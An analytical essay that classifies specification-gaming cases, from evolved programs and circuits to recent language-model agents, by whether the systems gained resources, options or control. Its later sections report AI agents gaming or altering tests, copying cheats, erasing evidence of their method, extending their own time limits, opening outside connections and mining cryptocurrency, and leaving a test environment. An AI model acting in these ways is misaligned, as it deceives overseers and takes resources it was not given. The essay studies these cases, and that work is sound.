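Hyper-parasites and cheaters gained computing time that belonged to other programs, and their later copies depended on it. It is much harder to say whether Ray meant to allow this. He had given each program its own processor, so one could argue that a program with two had broken the rules. But he left other programs' code open to use, and he built Tierra in the hope that it would produce structures and processes nobody had designed, which he reported as a success when they appeared.

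Ray writes that creatures in Tierra "invent their own fitness functions", unlike those in systems where the simulator does the copying and applies one criterion to every program. In Tierra, what helps a program leave copies depends on its neighbours, so a routine that works well among ordinary self-copying programs may be a liability among hyper-parasites. Ray also quotes Cariani, whose work on emergence he draws on, warning that such devices would be of little use for human purposes because their criteria might diverge from ours. Specification gaming also diverges from human purposes, but it requires a specification, and Ray gave the programs no particular task. *Specification Gaming Examples* has no entry for Tierra, and Lehman and colleagues list Tierra under convergence with biology.

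For the same reason, Tierra is weak evidence for instrumental convergence. The thesis is about agents with different goals, but every program in Tierra is selected for leaving copies, and copying uses processor time by design. We would therefore expect selection to favour programs that got more of it.

Programs could also succeed by copying themselves more efficiently. Ray expected his simple environment to favour programs that needed less processor time, and it did. But much of the evolution he observed consisted of programs evolving ways to exploit one another, which a defender of the thesis could cite as support. Like the locked ramps in hide-and-seek, this is a real finding about competition, but it concerns a single goal.

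### Free births in Polyworld

Polyworld contained a clearer mistake. Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* (1994) describes a flat simulated world of creatures with evolving bodies and small neural networks for brains. They can see, move, eat, mate and fight. Everything they do uses energy, including running their brains, and they replace it by eating. Food grows around the world, and creatures turn into food when they die.

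In some early runs, creatures evolved that Yaeger called "indolent cannibals". They hardly moved away from their parents or offspring. They mated with, fought and killed each other, and ate the dead.

Yaeger later explained the mistake on a page of video clips called *Polyworld Movies*. At the time, parents did not have to give up any energy to have a child, but the simulator gave every newborn a good supply. If N is the energy a newborn starts with, P is what its parents contribute, and C is everything spent on mating, on the child's short life, and on killing and eating it, then the group's gain from each child it eats is

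N − P − C.

With invented numbers, suppose that a newborn starts with 100 units and the other costs come to 20. When parents contribute nothing, the group gains 80 units per child. Yaeger fixed this by making the parents supply all of the newborn's energy, so that N and P are equal. The group then loses 20 units on each child it eats. (The settings could also guarantee every carcass a minimum amount of food, which might leave a smaller leak.)

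Killing the child wasted little of this energy. In the published version, each creature has one energy store for its health and another for its value as food. An attack drains only the first, so a creature can die in a fight with its food value almost intact.

The swimming creatures lost the energy they got from simulator errors to the water, but a Polyworld creature can store energy, up to a limit set by its body size, and later use it for anything it can do. Yaeger had not meant births to be a source of food. The cannibals therefore look like an unusually clear case of gaining a resource through an exploit.

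### Were the cannibals after the food?

Yaeger checked this by changing the simulation so that dead creatures left no food. Populations of the same kind still emerged. He concluded that the main advantage of staying at home was a ready supply of mates, and that food was secondary. The entry in *Specification Gaming Examples* instead describes the children mainly as food and mentions their use as mates in brackets.

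The accounting error is still relevant. Parents gave up none of their energy when a child was born, so they could mate repeatedly without giving away their reserves, and each child started with enough energy to mate too. The error could therefore have sustained a crowd of creatures that stayed in one place, even if none of them ate the children. After Yaeger made parents supply the energy for births, he still saw clusters, and the old behaviour occasionally returned near corners, where creatures that steered badly tended to collect, but he never again saw the static populations. Most likely, the energy created by the error sustained constant breeding, and cannibalism recovered some of what was left.

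It is also unclear what objective the cannibals satisfied. Early in a run, Polyworld can score creatures for eating, mating, moving, living a full lifespan and dying with energy in reserve. Some runs never need this score, and in the others the simulator uses it to create new creatures only until the population can sustain itself by breeding. After that, the only criterion is survival. Yaeger wanted to see whether complex behaviour would evolve, but for a while he got only cannibals, which began to worry him. They frustrated his aim by exploiting a flaw in the environment, so they come closer to specification gaming than anything in Tierra.

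Another Polyworld type, the "edge runners", spent their lives circling the rim of the world, where they easily found mates and the remains of other runners. They bred fast enough to reach the simulator's population limit, and creatures with other habits could then no longer reproduce. When survival is the only criterion, the number of living runners is the score, so each place the runners filled raised their score directly, as well as appearing to give them control over rivals. Memory in Tierra has the same double role, since every surviving copy occupies some. Processor time and energy are better examples of instrumental gains, because an organism has to spend them to produce offspring.

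### Playing dead in Avida

Avida, a later system for evolving self-copying programs, lets researchers reward an organism for performing a particular task by running its code faster, so it copies itself sooner. Discover (2005) describes how the physicist Chris Adami presented numbers to the organisms and sped up the reproduction of any that processed them in a useful way. An organism that could read two numbers reproduced faster, and one that could add them reproduced faster still.

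Charles Ofria, who directed the Michigan laboratory where much of this work took place, wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations. Faster replication would have confused the results, so he tried to prevent it. Lehman and colleagues report that he made the system pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise, the mutant went back into the population.

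Replication rates stayed level at first, then started to rise. Ofria eventually discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers, so the test recorded no improvement, and they replicated quickly once back in the main population. This behavior can evolve without any understanding of the test, because the filter removes fast mutants unless they also carry a mutation that happens to halt the program on those inputs.

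Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs like those in the main one. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. The organisms now performed the tasks that made them faster only some of the time, depending on the random inputs. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of not performing it during the test, and so of surviving.

The test eliminates half the mutants, but each mutant faces it only once, and the survivors benefit for as long as they reproduce. If ordinary organisms double every hour and those that occasionally perform the task triple, the 50 survivors from 100 such mutants become 450 after two hours, while 100 ordinary organisms become 400. Descendants with new mutations are tested again, so the real advantage would be smaller.

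### Whether playing dead gains anything

An organism that stops replicating during the test gains no computing time by doing so, but it keeps its place in the population and the faster code it already had. On a narrow view this is only protection, like pausing Tetris. However, the Tetris game stayed paused, while the Avida organisms resumed reproducing after the test.

The answer also depends on whether we consider a single organism or its line of descent. Evading the test preserves an organism's advantage, and it also lets a lineage build one advantage on another. The rising replication rates show that later organisms had a greater advantage than earlier ones. Some of that advantage came from tasks that Avida rewards with faster execution, so the lineage gained computing time that Ofria's filter was supposed to withhold. On that basis the answer to all three questions is yes, although the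 extra computing time came from the tasks, and playing dead only kept the filter from removing the organisms that performed them.

Avida is also the only one of these simulations in which organisms clearly obeyed a rule as written but defeated its purpose. Ofria wanted to keep replication rates from rising in the population, so the rule was that no mutant could replicate faster than its parent in the test. This was a limit rather than an objective, since the organisms still had nothing to maximise except their own survival. Lehman and colleagues nevertheless include the case among misspecified fitness functions, which is reasonable because the filter helped determine which organisms reproduced.

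Ofria capped how fast his organisms could replicate, whereas the hiders could lock as much as they liked. The organisms twice evolved a way past the cap, because it applied only to their behaviour in the test. He finally enforced it by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the main population and, during the experiment, deleting any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

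## Programs that disabled an opponent or tampered with the judge

The Avida organisms got past Ofria's test by behaving differently while it ran, but they left the test intact. Other programs stopped a rival from playing or damaged the test that scored them. Interference like this can change what others can do, change the measurement, or give the program something it can use elsewhere, such as money or computing time. Only the last of these would help with many different goals, and few of the classic cases involve it.

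### Opponents that could no longer play

In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen taught a graduate course on AI at the University of Texas at Austin that ended in a tournament. The students' programs played a kind of tic-tac-toe in which five in a row wins and the board has no edges. Lehman and colleagues report that most students submitted programs that search through possible moves, but one entry was an evolved neural network. It took the board as input and gave the coordinates of its move as output. The output units used an exponential function, so the network could choose a move extremely far away.

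The evolved program won many games by immediately moving to a very distant square. The rival programs enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. If a program stores every square at one byte each, a move a million squares away along both axes requires a trillion bytes, far more than a student's computer had in 1997. A program that stored only the occupied squares would have needed a few extra bytes. The trick worked because of how the rivals stored the board, and the rules allowed it.

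The answer to all three questions is yes. The network could determine whether its rival kept playing, its win depended on that, and the tournament was presumably meant to test play, not memory management. The network's control was complete, but it was brief because the match ended at once and the next rival started afresh. The network also had no use for the memory that its rivals ran out of. In Tierra, by contrast, a hyper-parasite took over another program's processor and used it.

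Programs have also evolved to crash a whole game. In *Using Genetically Optimized Artificial Intelligence to improve Gameplaying Fun for Strategical Games*, Salge, Lipski and colleagues (2008) used evolved programs to look for flaws in Rise of Atlantis, a turn-based strategy game. They started with up to 128 programs, matched them in random pairs and deleted the loser of each match until 32 were left to breed. An average program had about a one in four chance of surviving. If a crashed match had no loser, a program that could crash every game it was about to lose was certain to survive.

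Several of the strategy programs developed ways to crash the game, which Salge and colleagues attribute to the deletion of losers. Avoiding defeat let these programs play further matches and have offspring. Pausing Tetris also put off a defeat, but nothing came after the pause. Crashing the game is a gain in control, though a purely defensive one, since it stops both sides.

The bug behind one of the crashes also produced extra income. The game kept count of the people in each troop and removed the troop when the count fell to zero. A quirk in the hiring rules let a starving hero hire a troop of zero people. When that troop lost a person, its count went to −1 and the game never removed it. These "zombie" units could not die, produced food and gold every turn, and crashed the game when it tried to simulate a battle.

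Salge and colleagues don't explain the income, but the game's upkeep rules may explain it. Each person in a troop uses up one unit of food and one piece of gold per turn. If the game applied this rate to a troop of −1 people, the player would have gained one of each per turn.

Food and gold are clearly resources, but a crash destroys them along with the rest of the match. Salge and colleagues mention only the crash as an evolutionary advantage, and it isn't clear that the extra income ever helped a program win.

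Another program in the same study built up resources much more effectively without disabling anyone. It hired as many troops as it could, had them all harvest grain, sold what they didn't eat and used the money to hire more. This stayed profitable even as prices fell, because grain normally sold for only two pieces of gold and no price could drop below one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person harvests four units per turn, eats one, sells three at the minimum price and costs one piece of gold to keep. Each person then brings in two pieces of gold per turn. If a new recruit costs ten, the army grows by 20 per cent per turn and doubles in about four turns.

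The designers wanted players to gather resources, but not to sell unlimited grain at a guaranteed minimum price, and the strategy disappeared once they changed that minimum. This strategy is a better example of an instrumental gain than any of the crashes, because the program could use its growing army for whatever the match required.

*Specification Gaming Examples* says that Playfun, the program that paused Tetris, was about to lose a hockey game when it used a bug to make an opposing player disappear, which forced a draw. This case is harder to assess because the entry does not explain how a missing player leads to a draw. If the other team had to play on with fewer players, Playfun weakened its opponent, but if the game could not continue without the player, the bug worked more like a crash. Either way, Playfun gained some control over the opponent, but no extra player or anything else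 it could use in another game.

### Deleted answers and an empty list

GenProg is a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) consider it important mainly because it proved that a computer could generate useful patches for non-trivial bugs. GenProg judges candidate repairs with a set of tests, and those that pass more tests are likely to have more offspring.

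In some experiments, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still clearly broken. Lehman and colleagues explain that one program had deleted all the files when it ran, and the test was written so that missing files gave that program and all its peers a perfect score.

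This also passes the three questions. The candidate changed what the judge could measure, its score depended on the change, and nobody had meant to allow it. But the candidate gained little, because selection favours programs that score higher than their competitors. Suppose GenProg runs 40 candidates one after another, and the tenth deletes the files. The nine before it keep their ordinary scores, but the 30 after it also score perfectly. If nobody restores the files, every candidate in the next generation gets a perfect score whether or not it deletes anything, so selection no longer favours deletion. The incident is better described as one random change with a large effect than as tampering that evolved gradually.

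Another GenProg repair exploited a weakness in its tests without changing anything outside the program. MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order. The tests evidently did not check that the output contained the same numbers as the input.

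Restoring the judge to its original state would distinguish the two cases. With the answer files back in place, the broken programs would lose their perfect scores. The sorting program would still pass its tests because it never altered them. It exploited a flaw without gaining resources, options or control.

### Eurisko's rule that took the credit

Douglas Lenat developed the program Eurisko at Stanford to discover new concepts and heuristics, or rules of thumb. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, a "game-playing agent" earned points by falsely inserting its name as the author of valuable items. In *EURISKO* (1983), however, Lenat writes that the credit went to a single rule inside the program, called H59, and he describes the episode as part of Eurisko's work on heuristics, not games.

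Eurisko gave each item a number from 0 to 1000, called its Worth. The heuristic H59 quickly reached 999, so Lenat examined it to find out what made it so good. H59 listed itself as one of the discoverers whenever a new conjecture with a high Worth appeared. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), which the catalog cites, also attributes the trick to a heuristic. The catalog's wording may come from the rest of the article, which begins with Eurisko winning a tournament of the war game Traveller.

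When several rules were relevant to a task, Eurisko preferred those with higher Worth, other things being equal. False credit could therefore have brought H59 more running time and so more chances to receive credit, which would be an instrumental gain. This is plausible, but Lenat does not report that H59 ran more often as its Worth rose, and Eurisko's choice also depended on other properties, such as how specific a rule was and how long it took to run.

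Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly difficult to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguards he added. He eventually protected a small part of the code so that the rest of the system could not modify it.

Another of Eurisko's rules was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. The rule could have eliminated every other rule that Eurisko had created, but it was itself machine-made, and Eurisko chose it as one of the first to eliminate.

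Eurisko's fleet for the 1981 Traveller tournament gave it a more useful advantage. The catalog describes the ships as defenceless, but Lenat writes that most of them had heavy armour. The fleet also included a tiny, agile ship that ordinary weapons could not hit. If Eurisko was losing, it could leave this ship in the front line while it withdrew and repaired the others, in effect restarting the battle. Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, who surrendered without fighting.

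The option to restart a losing battle is valuable, and the organisers later banned repairs. But Lenat, Eurisko's designer, wanted to win under the rules as they stood and saw nothing wrong with using loopholes, so the fleet did exactly what he wanted even though it gamed the organisers' rules.

### A hand in front of the camera

In a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, a robot hand was supposed to learn to grasp an object from people's judgments of its behaviour. *Specification Gaming Examples* records that it instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The hand needn't have had any idea of a viewer to learn this, although the entry uses the word "pretends". If people approve of what looks like a grasp, training makes that position more likely.

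The hand misled the people watching but left the evidence intact, so a second camera would have shown the gap between the hand and the object, and the evaluators could have changed their minds. After GenProg's candidate deleted the answer files, nobody could check a program against them without a backup. Unlike the hand's position, which affected only how people judged the hand, the deletion also affected the scores of other programs.

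The difference is smaller if people's judgments are used to train a model that assigns the reward, because a mistaken approval can then affect many later episodes. But the people still made that mistake themselves, and the hand could not change a judgment after they gave it.

The table separates what each program did to others, what it did to the measurement and what it could use elsewhere.

| Case | Effect on others | Effect on the measurement | Gain usable elsewhere |
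|---|---|---|---|
| Distant tic-tac-toe move | Rival crashed | None | None |
| Crashed strategy games | Match stopped for both sides | Probably no loser recorded | Food and gold in one version, until the crash |
| Vanishing hockey player | Opponent lost a player | None | None reported |
| Deleted answer files | Peers also scored perfectly | Correct answers gone | None |
| Empty list | None | None, though the score was misleading | None |
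| Eurisko's rule H59 | Possibly less running time for other rules | False credit | Possibly running time |
| Robot hand | None | Viewers misjudged the grasp | None |

Tampering with a judge could still matter a great deal, because what a system gets next often depends on its score. If a company gave more computing time to whichever program passed the most tests, a program could get more time by faking its score. H59 is the only case in the table where the score may have worked like this.

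### Coding agents and their tests

Developers often use automated tests to check software written by AI agents, so these agents have judges much like GenProg's. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported reward hacking in realistic software tasks, mainly by OpenAI's model o3. A separate test of five models, *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, also found that o3 did this by far the most, often even when the instructions forbade it. That test used another language model to decide what counted as hacking.

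Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, measured how training affects specification gaming. In two of their eight settings, a model had three attempts at a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, and it could decline to submit anything. A solution that passed every test, including the faulty one, counted as gaming.

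Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models. The second model in each pair had received additional reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, and it gamed its task more often in every pair, by between 32 and 170 per cent. These are relative increases, so a rise of 170 per cent would take a rate of 5 per cent to 13.5 per cent. On average, the rate rose by 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others. They suggest that the rise may have been larger in coding because much of the training involved coding.

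An agent can pass a faulty test without tampering by writing code that gives the wrong answer the test expects. This leaves the judge intact, as the empty list did. Changing the test is closer to deleting the answer files.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) counts both as cheating and does not give separate rates for them. Its 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents based on six commercial models. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, along with instructions not to change or bypass tests and to report any task they could not complete as specified.

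When agents worked alone, 7 per cent of them cheated. In teams that shared a record of one another's work, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it.

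In the team experiment, 94 per cent of agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. The models also differed, with Claude Opus 5.5 reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

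In another experiment, Vaid placed one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when honest agents kept quiet, but reached only 12 per cent when they posted warnings about the faulty test.

The agent that cheated first influenced the agents that copied it, but it could not decide what they did, and their cheating did not raise its score. GenProg's file-deleting candidate also helped its peers without benefiting from their success, although those programs didn't have to copy anything because the same broken judge scored them all.

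Vaid's agents did not store anything for later tasks either. On a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent, so most of the effect disappeared.

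These rates are mainly useful as evidence of how much the same model's behaviour depends on what it sees others get away with. They do not show how often agents cheat in everyday work, because no correct solution could pass all the tests and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

METR's 2026 Frontier Risk Report includes a case in which an internal OpenAI model was told to use particular software for a task. According to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, the model did the task another way and added code to erase the evidence of how it had reached its answer. This goes further than passing a faulty test, because it removes information a person would need to discover the shortcut. The article does not report that the model gained anything it could use elsewhere.

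METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without people knowing. Such a group would have computing time that it could use for many purposes. The conclusion doesn't claim that any agents had started one.

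## Systems that used means they were not given

The agents in METR's rogue-deployment scenario would run on computing time that nobody had assigned to them. Some much older systems also used things their designers had not provided or had deliberately taken away, such as radio signals from nearby computers or a gripper that was supposed to stay shut. In several of these older cases, the system was no better equipped afterwards.

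### A circuit that worked as a radio

In a simulation, the programmer decides in advance what can affect what. Evolutionary algorithms can also work with real electronics, where a computer sets the switches on a circuit board and scores what the resulting circuit does. That circuit can respond to anything in the room that affects electronics, including things the researcher hasn't thought of.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a voltage that rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second (25 kHz). Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor and a resistor, but large capacitors are hard to build into a chip, so Layzell supplied ten transistors and no capacitors.

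Transistors wired together at random hardly ever oscillate. When Layzell rewarded only oscillation, evolution had nothing to build on, so he also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was just noise. For a signal faster than 60 cycles a second, the score was

fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

The symbols mean the following.

- a is the average amplitude of the output.
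- f is its average frequency over 20 samples, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies among them.
- f_target is the wanted frequency, 25 kHz.
- k is a constant, whose value makes a perfectly steady 25 kHz signal worth 3 points on top of a.

A steady signal at 20 kHz earns 2.4 points on top of a, and one that averages 25 kHz but varies between 20 and 30 kHz earns 2. A signal at or below 60 Hz earns only a, because Layzell did not want the 50 Hz hum of the British mains to count as oscillation.

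Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. Some circuits scored well without oscillating properly. On an oscilloscope, their output was a weak signal whose frequency changed rapidly. Bird and Layzell think these circuits amplified radio signals from PCs in the laboratory. The 20 samples covered only two thousandths of a second, and the signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

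The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as the aerial. They led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, so the faint voltages that radio waves produce did not drain away. In many of the non-oscillating circuits, the output voltage also rose when someone brought a hand close and stayed up while they remained there.

This is specification gaming because the circuit repeated a signal from another source, whereas Layzell wanted one that generated its own. The reward for amplitude was meant as an intermediate step, like the soccer robot's reward for touching the ball, but evolution did not progress beyond that step.

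It is less obvious whether the circuit gained anything. Bird and Layzell describe the radio as a new sensor, which the circuit acquired without a designer deciding what it should sense. New information can be very useful, just as seeing an opponent's cards gives a player more ways to win with the same hand.

But the circuit only passed the signal to its output, where the fitness function scored it at once, so there was no later step for the signal to help with. The aerial was therefore only a way of producing the output. It would have been an instrumental gain if Layzell had scored the circuit on switching something at the right moment, because the circuit could then have used the same signal as a clock.

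The circuit also depended on its surroundings, and so did others on the same board. Some circuits in Layzell's earlier experiments used the oscilloscope that was measuring them as an electrical path to ground, and they stopped working when he unplugged it. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Reloading them made them work again, with the iron on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order.

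These circuits had fewer options than a conventional oscillator, which also works in other rooms. In the oscilloscope case, the circuit needed the instrument that measured it as a component. This resembles tampering with a judge, but the circuit did not falsify the instrument's reading.

### A chip that used disconnected cells

Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) describes the best-known evolved circuit. Thompson used a chip with 4,096 small logic cells that a computer can rewire at any time. In a ten-by-ten corner of the chip, he tried to evolve a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one tone and at zero for the other.

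Telling the two tones apart would be easy with a clock, but Thompson did not supply one. A signal crosses a cell in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, so the circuit had to build very long delays from very short ones. Each of the 50 circuits in a generation listened to ten half-second bursts of tone. At that rate, 5,000 generations take about two weeks, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks.

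The final circuit separated the tones perfectly. To find out how, Thompson held the output of one cell after another constant and kept each change that did no harm. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of those had no connected path to the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit perform worse, in one case much worse. Thompson suggests that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

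The circuit also depended on temperature, though less than its reputation suggests. Thompson reports that it worked perfectly across the whole ten-degree range that the population had been exposed to during evolution, whereas Lehman and colleagues say it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C, the output flickered to the wrong value for a small fraction of the time on one of the two tones. The circuit had no time reference except the natural delays of its components, which change with temperature.

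Unlike the radio, this circuit did what its designer had asked. The disconnected cells were inside the corner that Thompson had allotted, so it did not take over any part of the chip he had withheld. He had also deliberately left out the usual design rules to see what evolution would do with the physics of the silicon. The circuit used what it had efficiently but lost some flexibility. When Thompson loaded it into a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, although another member of the final population did almost perfectly there.

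### A gripper that was supposed to stay shut

The clearest classic case of a system regaining options involves a robot arm and a small box on a table. In 2015, Ecarlat and colleagues wanted to collect many different ways of moving the box to as many places as possible, in an experiment that Lehman and colleagues retell. They used an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which sorts candidates by what they do and keeps the best of each kind rather than a single overall best.

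With a working gripper, the arm learned to push the box, pick it up and throw it into a basket. The researchers then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close. They expected the arm to only push the box around.

Evolution produced a movement that used the box to open the gripper. The arm pushed the box towards its base, drew the closed gripper in as well, and then swept the gripper quickly across the table into the box. The impact forced the fingers apart, and they held the box firmly. The arm could then carry the box to a wide range of positions.

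Suppose pushing can leave the box in four places and carrying can leave it in 19 (both numbers are invented). If each place is a permanent outcome, the formula n/(n + 1) gives the arm a POWER of 0.80 without the grip and 0.95 with it.

The researchers wanted the search as a whole to reach many places, so the extra options were partly the score itself, as the number of living edge runners was in Polyworld. Within a single run, however, gripping the box mattered only as a means of moving it, because the search sorted each movement by where the box ended up.

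The arm gained the same thing whatever the reason the gripper was disabled, but whether the designers meant to allow that gain depends on the reason. If the researchers were imitating damage, the arm did what an owner would hope for. If they had locked the gripper to keep the arm from picking things up, the arm got around a restriction they meant to impose. Lehman and colleagues do not give the reason and say only that the result went beyond expectations.

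An older case from the same collection is clearly one of damage, because the system regained a movement it was always supposed to have and that nobody had meant to withhold. In 1996 Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to steer a simulated robot arm to a point in the air, and evolution suddenly took five times as long as before. A bug had disabled the arm's main motor, so it could not turn towards distant targets. The arm still reached them by moving its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipping it back. This swung the whole robot round a little, and the arm repeated the movement until it reached the target.

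Systems sometimes find surprising solutions without breaking a restriction. In another MAP-Elites experiment, Cully and colleagues looked for the fastest way a six-legged robot could walk depending on how much it used each foot, including not at all. They thought it would be impossible to walk without using any feet, but evolution produced a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The robot obeyed the restriction on its feet, and it had always been free to use its elbows.

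### Time limits

A limit on computing time is a natural place to look for instrumental gains. In one GenProg experiment, the researchers capped candidate repairs' use of the processor to stop them from running out of control. Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg then produced programs that slept forever.

A sleeping program executes no instructions, and the processor does other work in the meantime. If the cap is ten seconds of processor time, a program that computes for a hundredth of a second and then sleeps can occupy the test all night on a thousandth of its allowance. These programs got around the limit by giving up the processor time it was meant to ration. Lehman and colleagues don't explain how a program that never finishes could score well, and perhaps it only avoided a penalty.

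The AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI released in 2024, used existing language models to propose machine learning experiments, write and run the code for them, and write up the results. Sakana reported that when some experiments ran past the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

When such an edit takes effect, the answer to all three questions is yes. The system gains extra time, the experiment can't finish without that time, and the limit was there to prevent the system from taking it. The gain is modest, since the extra time goes to the experiment that ran over. The edit was about the most obvious fix for a program that could change its own code. A human programmer who saw a timeout error might well do the same, though a careful one would first ask who had set the limit and why.

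The AI Scientist's language models had learned from human text, in which people quite often raise time limits. Unlike GenProg's candidates, the system did not develop this behavior through thousands of rounds of selection on the experiments themselves.

### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

A stranger case involves ROME, a language model that a team at the Chinese company Alibaba trained to do programming tasks with software tools. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes how a firewall detected a burst of security violations from their training servers, including attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

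The developers first suspected a configuration error or an intruder, but the violations recurred across several runs with no clear pattern in time. When they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, they found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and executing code. In the model's logs, they saw that the agent had started the relevant steps itself.

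In one instance, the agent opened a connection from a company server to an outside machine, which could then send commands back to the server. Firewalls mainly block connections that start outside, so this one could get past them. The agent also diverted graphics processors, the chips that ran the training, to mining cryptocurrency.

ROME gained far more than the systems in the classic cases, because the remote connection and computing power it obtained could both serve many purposes.

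It is unclear whether the tunnel and the mining helped the agent's score. *Let It Flow* reports that no prompt asked for either and that the tasks did not require them. The developers name no reward that the mining raised. Automated tests checked the agent's programming work, and mining does not help a program pass its tests. If anything, it took processors away from training.

The developers call the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of tool use under reinforcement learning, but their evidence fits a side effect better than a means to the system's goal.

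Reinforcement learning can temporarily strengthen useless actions. If the agent happened to start mining in an episode that also passed its tests, training would have made every step in that episode slightly more likely, including the mining. A language model that has read a lot of code may occasionally try mining without needing the proceeds. This is only a possible explanation, and the developers do not test it.

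The developers could test whether the mining was a means to the reward by blocking it, without otherwise changing the tasks, and seeing whether the agent's reward fell. Yaeger ran a similar test on the cannibals of Polyworld when he took away their food. If the reward did not fall and the agent kept trying to mine, the mining was not a means to the reward. The case would then support instrumental convergence less than the story suggests, but the mining would still concern whoever pays for the processors.

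### What else the gains could be used for

Two companies have since reported incidents with more capable models. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that models had left a test environment and obtained answers to the test from another company's systems. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described unintended actions by Claude models on real websites, with minimal impact in the cases found so far.

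The models in OpenAI's report gained access to the outside world, which is useful for almost anything, and the answers to one test, which were useful only for that test. In that respect the answers were like the undefended goal that the football agent gained by kicking the ball out of play. The models needed the access to get the answers, so both served the score, and OpenAI's evidence suggests the models were aiming only to solve the test.

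Anthropic's cases are more mixed. In some, Claude gained access to restricted data, which gave it more options, at least for that task. In others, Claude submitted a form it should not have, and it is hard to see what it gained by doing so.

Among the older systems, the arm with the forced grip comes closest to OpenAI's models. It overcame a restriction, gained a grip, and used it to reach its result, but the grip was only useful for moving a box around a table. The radio circuit reached beyond its board but could only repeat the signal it picked up there. ROME had a resource with far wider uses, but that resource had no known connection to its reward.

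In OpenAI's case, the system gained something useful for many purposes, and the gain clearly helped its score. The case is also much closer than any of the classic ones to Carlsmith's electrical grid system, which hacks into more computers for a similarly narrow goal.

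## How much of the catalog involves a gain in resources, options or control

In 16 of the 62 entries in the April 2024 copy of *Specification Gaming Examples*, the system gained resources, options or control, the gain raised its later score, and the designers had not meant to allow it. This classification is the report's own. Nine of the 16 clearly meet all three conditions, and the other seven could reasonably be excluded.

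The table sorts all 62 entries by what the system ended up with, whether or not the gain helped its score or went against the designers' intentions.

| Outcome | Clear cases | Disputed cases placed here | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | Creatures that suffocated themselves for energy; Polyworld's cannibals; the extra key in Montezuma's Revenge; merged weapons in Elite Dangerous | Avida organisms that played dead; CycleGAN's hidden data | 6 |
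| Option | Football throw-in; forced gripper; Eurisko's fleet | Robots that climbed walls | 4 |
| Control | Ramps pushed out of the hide-and-seek arena; distant tic-tac-toe move; crashed strategy games; vanishing hockey player; deleted answer files; Doom monsters that held their fire | Treasure room in Montezuma's Revenge; Q\*bert level that did not end; wall sensor | 9 |
| Score only | 41 entries, grouped below | Eurisko's rule H59; Sonic agent that slipped through walls | 43 |

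Nineteen entries therefore involve some gain. The next table shows how much the totals change if none of the disputed cases count as gains, or if all of them do.

| Grade | All disputes against | Count used here | All disputes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any gain | 13 | 19 | 21 |
| A gain that raised the later score | 11 | 17 | 21 |
| Such a gain outside the designers' intentions | 9 | 16 | 21 |

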